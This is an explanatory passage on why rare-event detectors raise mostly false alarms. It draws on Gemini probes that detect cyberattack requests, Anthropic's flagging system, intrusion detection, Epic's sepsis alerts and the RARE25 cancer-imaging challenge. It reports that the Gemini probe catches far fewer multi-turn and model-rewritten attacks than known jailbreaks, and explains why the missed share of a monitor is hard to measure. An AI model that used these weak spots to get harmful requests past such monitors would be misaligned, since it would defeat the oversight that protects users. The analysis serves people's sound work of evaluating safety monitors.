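*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for different kinds of user. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and say their work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The rates below are for the probe they chose for further experiments and come from test sets, some built from real user traffic.

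| Harmless prompts | FPR | Attacks | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary coding | 0.7% | Short | 91% |
| Long, ordinary coding | 1.2% | Long | 97% |
| Short, about security | 6.7% | Known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Several turns, about security | 11.5% | Several turns | 74% |
| | | Rewritten by a language model | 58% |

A security professional can therefore expect about ten times as many false alarms as an ordinary programmer. The last FPR is rough because the published percentages for that set are consistent with only 61 conversations, of which 7 would be false positives.

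The main measure in the paper is a weighted average of such error rates at a single threshold, with a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counting ten times as much as a missed attack. Unlike AUROC, this measure requires the company to decide how much each kind of error matters. The best results on it came from letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the error bars are wide.

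### When half the alarms are true

At an FPR of 0.7%, the probe raises 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts. With a recall of 91%, half of its alarms would be true if about one prompt in 130 were an attack. If we assume that only one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the probe would raise 91 true alarms and about 7,000 false ones per million prompts.

Anthropic's system flagged 500 queries per million. If we assume that half of those flags were correct and that recall was 90%, about 280 queries per million would be harmful, or one in 3,600.

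Computer security researchers met this problem long ago in intrusion detection, where software watches the activity on a network for signs of an attack. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits such systems. Axelsson illustrates the argument with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, the chance that a person with a positive result has it is

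$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 1\%$$

Axelsson admits to having found this surprising. The same arithmetic shows why a better recall hardly helps. Assume that a network logs a million events a day and that 100 of them belong to attacks:

| Recall | FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
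| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Perfect recall adds one true alarm a day, while cutting the FPR to a tenth removes 9,000 false ones.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turns the prevalence formula into a minimum requirement. For at least half of all flags to be true at a prevalence of $\pi$, a detector needs

$$\frac{\text{Recall}}{\text{FPR}} \geq \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

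The ratio must be at least 99 when one item in 100 is positive and at least 9,999 when one in 10,000 is. The Gemini probe's ratio on short prompts is about 130. Pollanen applies the rule to tools that predict whether defendants released before trial will be arrested for a violent crime. If 3% of defendants are arrested for such a crime, the tools need a ratio of 32, but Pollanen estimates that their ratios are about 2 to 6. Recalibrating the scores can't close this gap, because it doesn't change their order.

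### Sepsis alarms in hospitals

Epic, which supplies patient record software to many US hospitals, also provides a model that scores patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the first version, tested on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of patients. These figures imply about 6,900 alerts, of which 843 were true, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

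The model's AUROC of 0.63 was a fair guide to its low recall. From that AUROC, the equal-spread model predicts a recall of 31% at an FPR of 17%, close to the actual 33%. But Epic had reported much higher AUROCs. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* gives Epic's own interval as 0.76 to 0.83, compared with a pooled value of 0.65 from outside studies. A hospital that relied on an AUROC of 0.80 would have expected to catch about 59% of cases at the same FPR.

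Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a positive. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis isn't wrong but defines sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Epic's first model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion.

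Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

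| | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but a larger share of Oregon's alarms are true because sepsis is more than three times as common at Oregon. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate, Oregon's precision would be about 8%. The equal-spread model predicts false positive rates of 15%, 11%, 6% and 4% from the four AUROCs, close to the measured rates, so the top of the ranking in these hospitals wasn't unusually weak for their AUROCs. Most alarms were false because sepsis is uncommon, and AUROC by design doesn't take into account how common a condition is.

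The table counts each visit once, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues evaluated each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours, precision fell to between 2% and 4%. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but precision would still be low.

The 60% recall also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because the model gives no reliable score that early without a blood count. At Michigan these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers recall there from 60% to 42%.

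### A test at one positive in a hundred

Developers can look for this problem before deployment by testing at a realistic prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes the RARE25 challenge, in which 11 teams built models to find early cancer in images of the oesophagus. The challenge used stored images, so it did not measure how doctors would respond to the alarms.

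The hidden test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with early cancer, a prevalence of 12%. To imitate routine check-ups, the organisers kept all the normal images and drew just enough cancer images to have one for every 100 normal ones. They repeated the draw 1,000 times. The winning model had an AUROC of 0.920 on the full set. At a recall of 90%, its precision was 32% on the full set but 3.5% at the one-to-100 ratio, where no team reached 4%. The 32% implies that the winning model flagged about 27% of normal images, roughly what the equal-spread model predicts from an AUROC of 0.920.

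The change in prevalence also changed which team had the highest AP. On the full set, the winning team had the highest AP, 0.822. At one to 100, a team from the University of Tokyo had the highest median AP, 0.532, and the winning team came first in fewer than 1% of the draws.

The Tokyo team's AP is more than fifty times the chance level of about 0.01, yet at 90% recall, fewer than 4% of the images it flagged showed cancer. Its AP is probably high because the obvious cancers are at the top of its list, while the subtle ones are mixed in with thousands of normal images. Jaspers and colleagues therefore chose the winner by precision at 90% recall, and they say it is essential to report such a measure with its uncertainty. Even by that measure, the winning team came first in only 60% of the draws.

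### When traffic differs from the test data

RARE25 changed only the proportions of positives and negatives. In a deployed system, the items can also change, which can change the FPR at a fixed threshold, as in Gao's AgentDojo test. When nearly all alarms are false, doubling the FPR roughly halves precision.

The change can be modest. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. It can also be enormous, as it was for two of the probes that Kramár and colleagues rejected. They had trained both on short prompts and set the thresholds on short prompts:

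| | FPR, short | FPR, long | Recall, short | Recall, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe using the highest token scores | 1.1% | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| Probe using a weighted average | 0.3% | 0% | 90% | 12% |

The long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The first probe adds up each component's highest token score, and a longer prompt offers more chances of a high score, which probably explains the false alarms. The second probe averages scores across tokens, so a short harmful passage can have little effect on the result. If we assume that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, about one in 13 of the first probe's alarms on short prompts would be correct, compared with one in 820 on long prompts.

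AUROC might not reveal either failure. If long prompts raise all scores by the same amount, the AUROC on those prompts alone stays the same, and the company can fix the probe with a separate threshold for them. If long prompts also change how the scores are ordered, a new threshold won't be enough. The Tokyo team in RARE25 had the second problem. Its model had a mean AUROC of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images, but 0.771 on a separate development set.

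The sepsis model shows that thresholds don't transfer between hospitals either. Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch 60% of cases, while Michigan needed 14. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold, it would have had fewer false alarms but missed more patients.

### Harm that nobody flagged

A company can measure its flag rate exactly, and it can estimate precision by having people read the flagged items. It can't estimate recall from those items alone, because recall also depends on the harmful items that the monitor didn't flag. Suppose a monitor flags 500 requests in a million and reviewers find that 250 of them are harmful. Its recall is about 90% if it missed 28 other harmful requests, but 10% if it missed 2,250.

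Evaluators could read a random sample of the unflagged requests, but harmful ones are so rare that the sample has to be huge. If they read 10,000 and find none harmful, the unflagged requests could still include about 300 harmful ones, and recall could be as low as 45%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, they would have to read about 108,000 and find none harmful. Even this assumes they recognise every harmful request they read, including those an attacker has disguised.

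Reading requests that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. In Anthropic's system, for example, reviewers could sample from the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes on. But this misses harmful requests that the probe scores low. Adding known attacks to the traffic measures recall only on attacks of that kind, and the Gemini probe's recall ranged from 58% to 98% depending on the kind of attack.

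Without labels for the unflagged items, AUROC and AP are also unknown. Counting those items as harmless can inflate both measures. In the simulated list with 90 harmful items at the top and ten at the bottom, both are 0.90. If reviewers find only the first 90 and an engineer counts the other ten as harmless, both rise to 1. Calculating AUROC on the flagged items alone avoids this error, but the result describes only the order within the review queue.

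Hospital records have a milder version of the same fault. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so their data leave out any sepsis that nobody treated. An alarm may also prompt a doctor to place those orders, so the records can count a false alarm as a true one. To check for this, they compared sepsis rates before and after the new model came into use and found no significant change. A company that learns of harmful requests only through its own monitor can't make this check, because it has no independent rate to compare.
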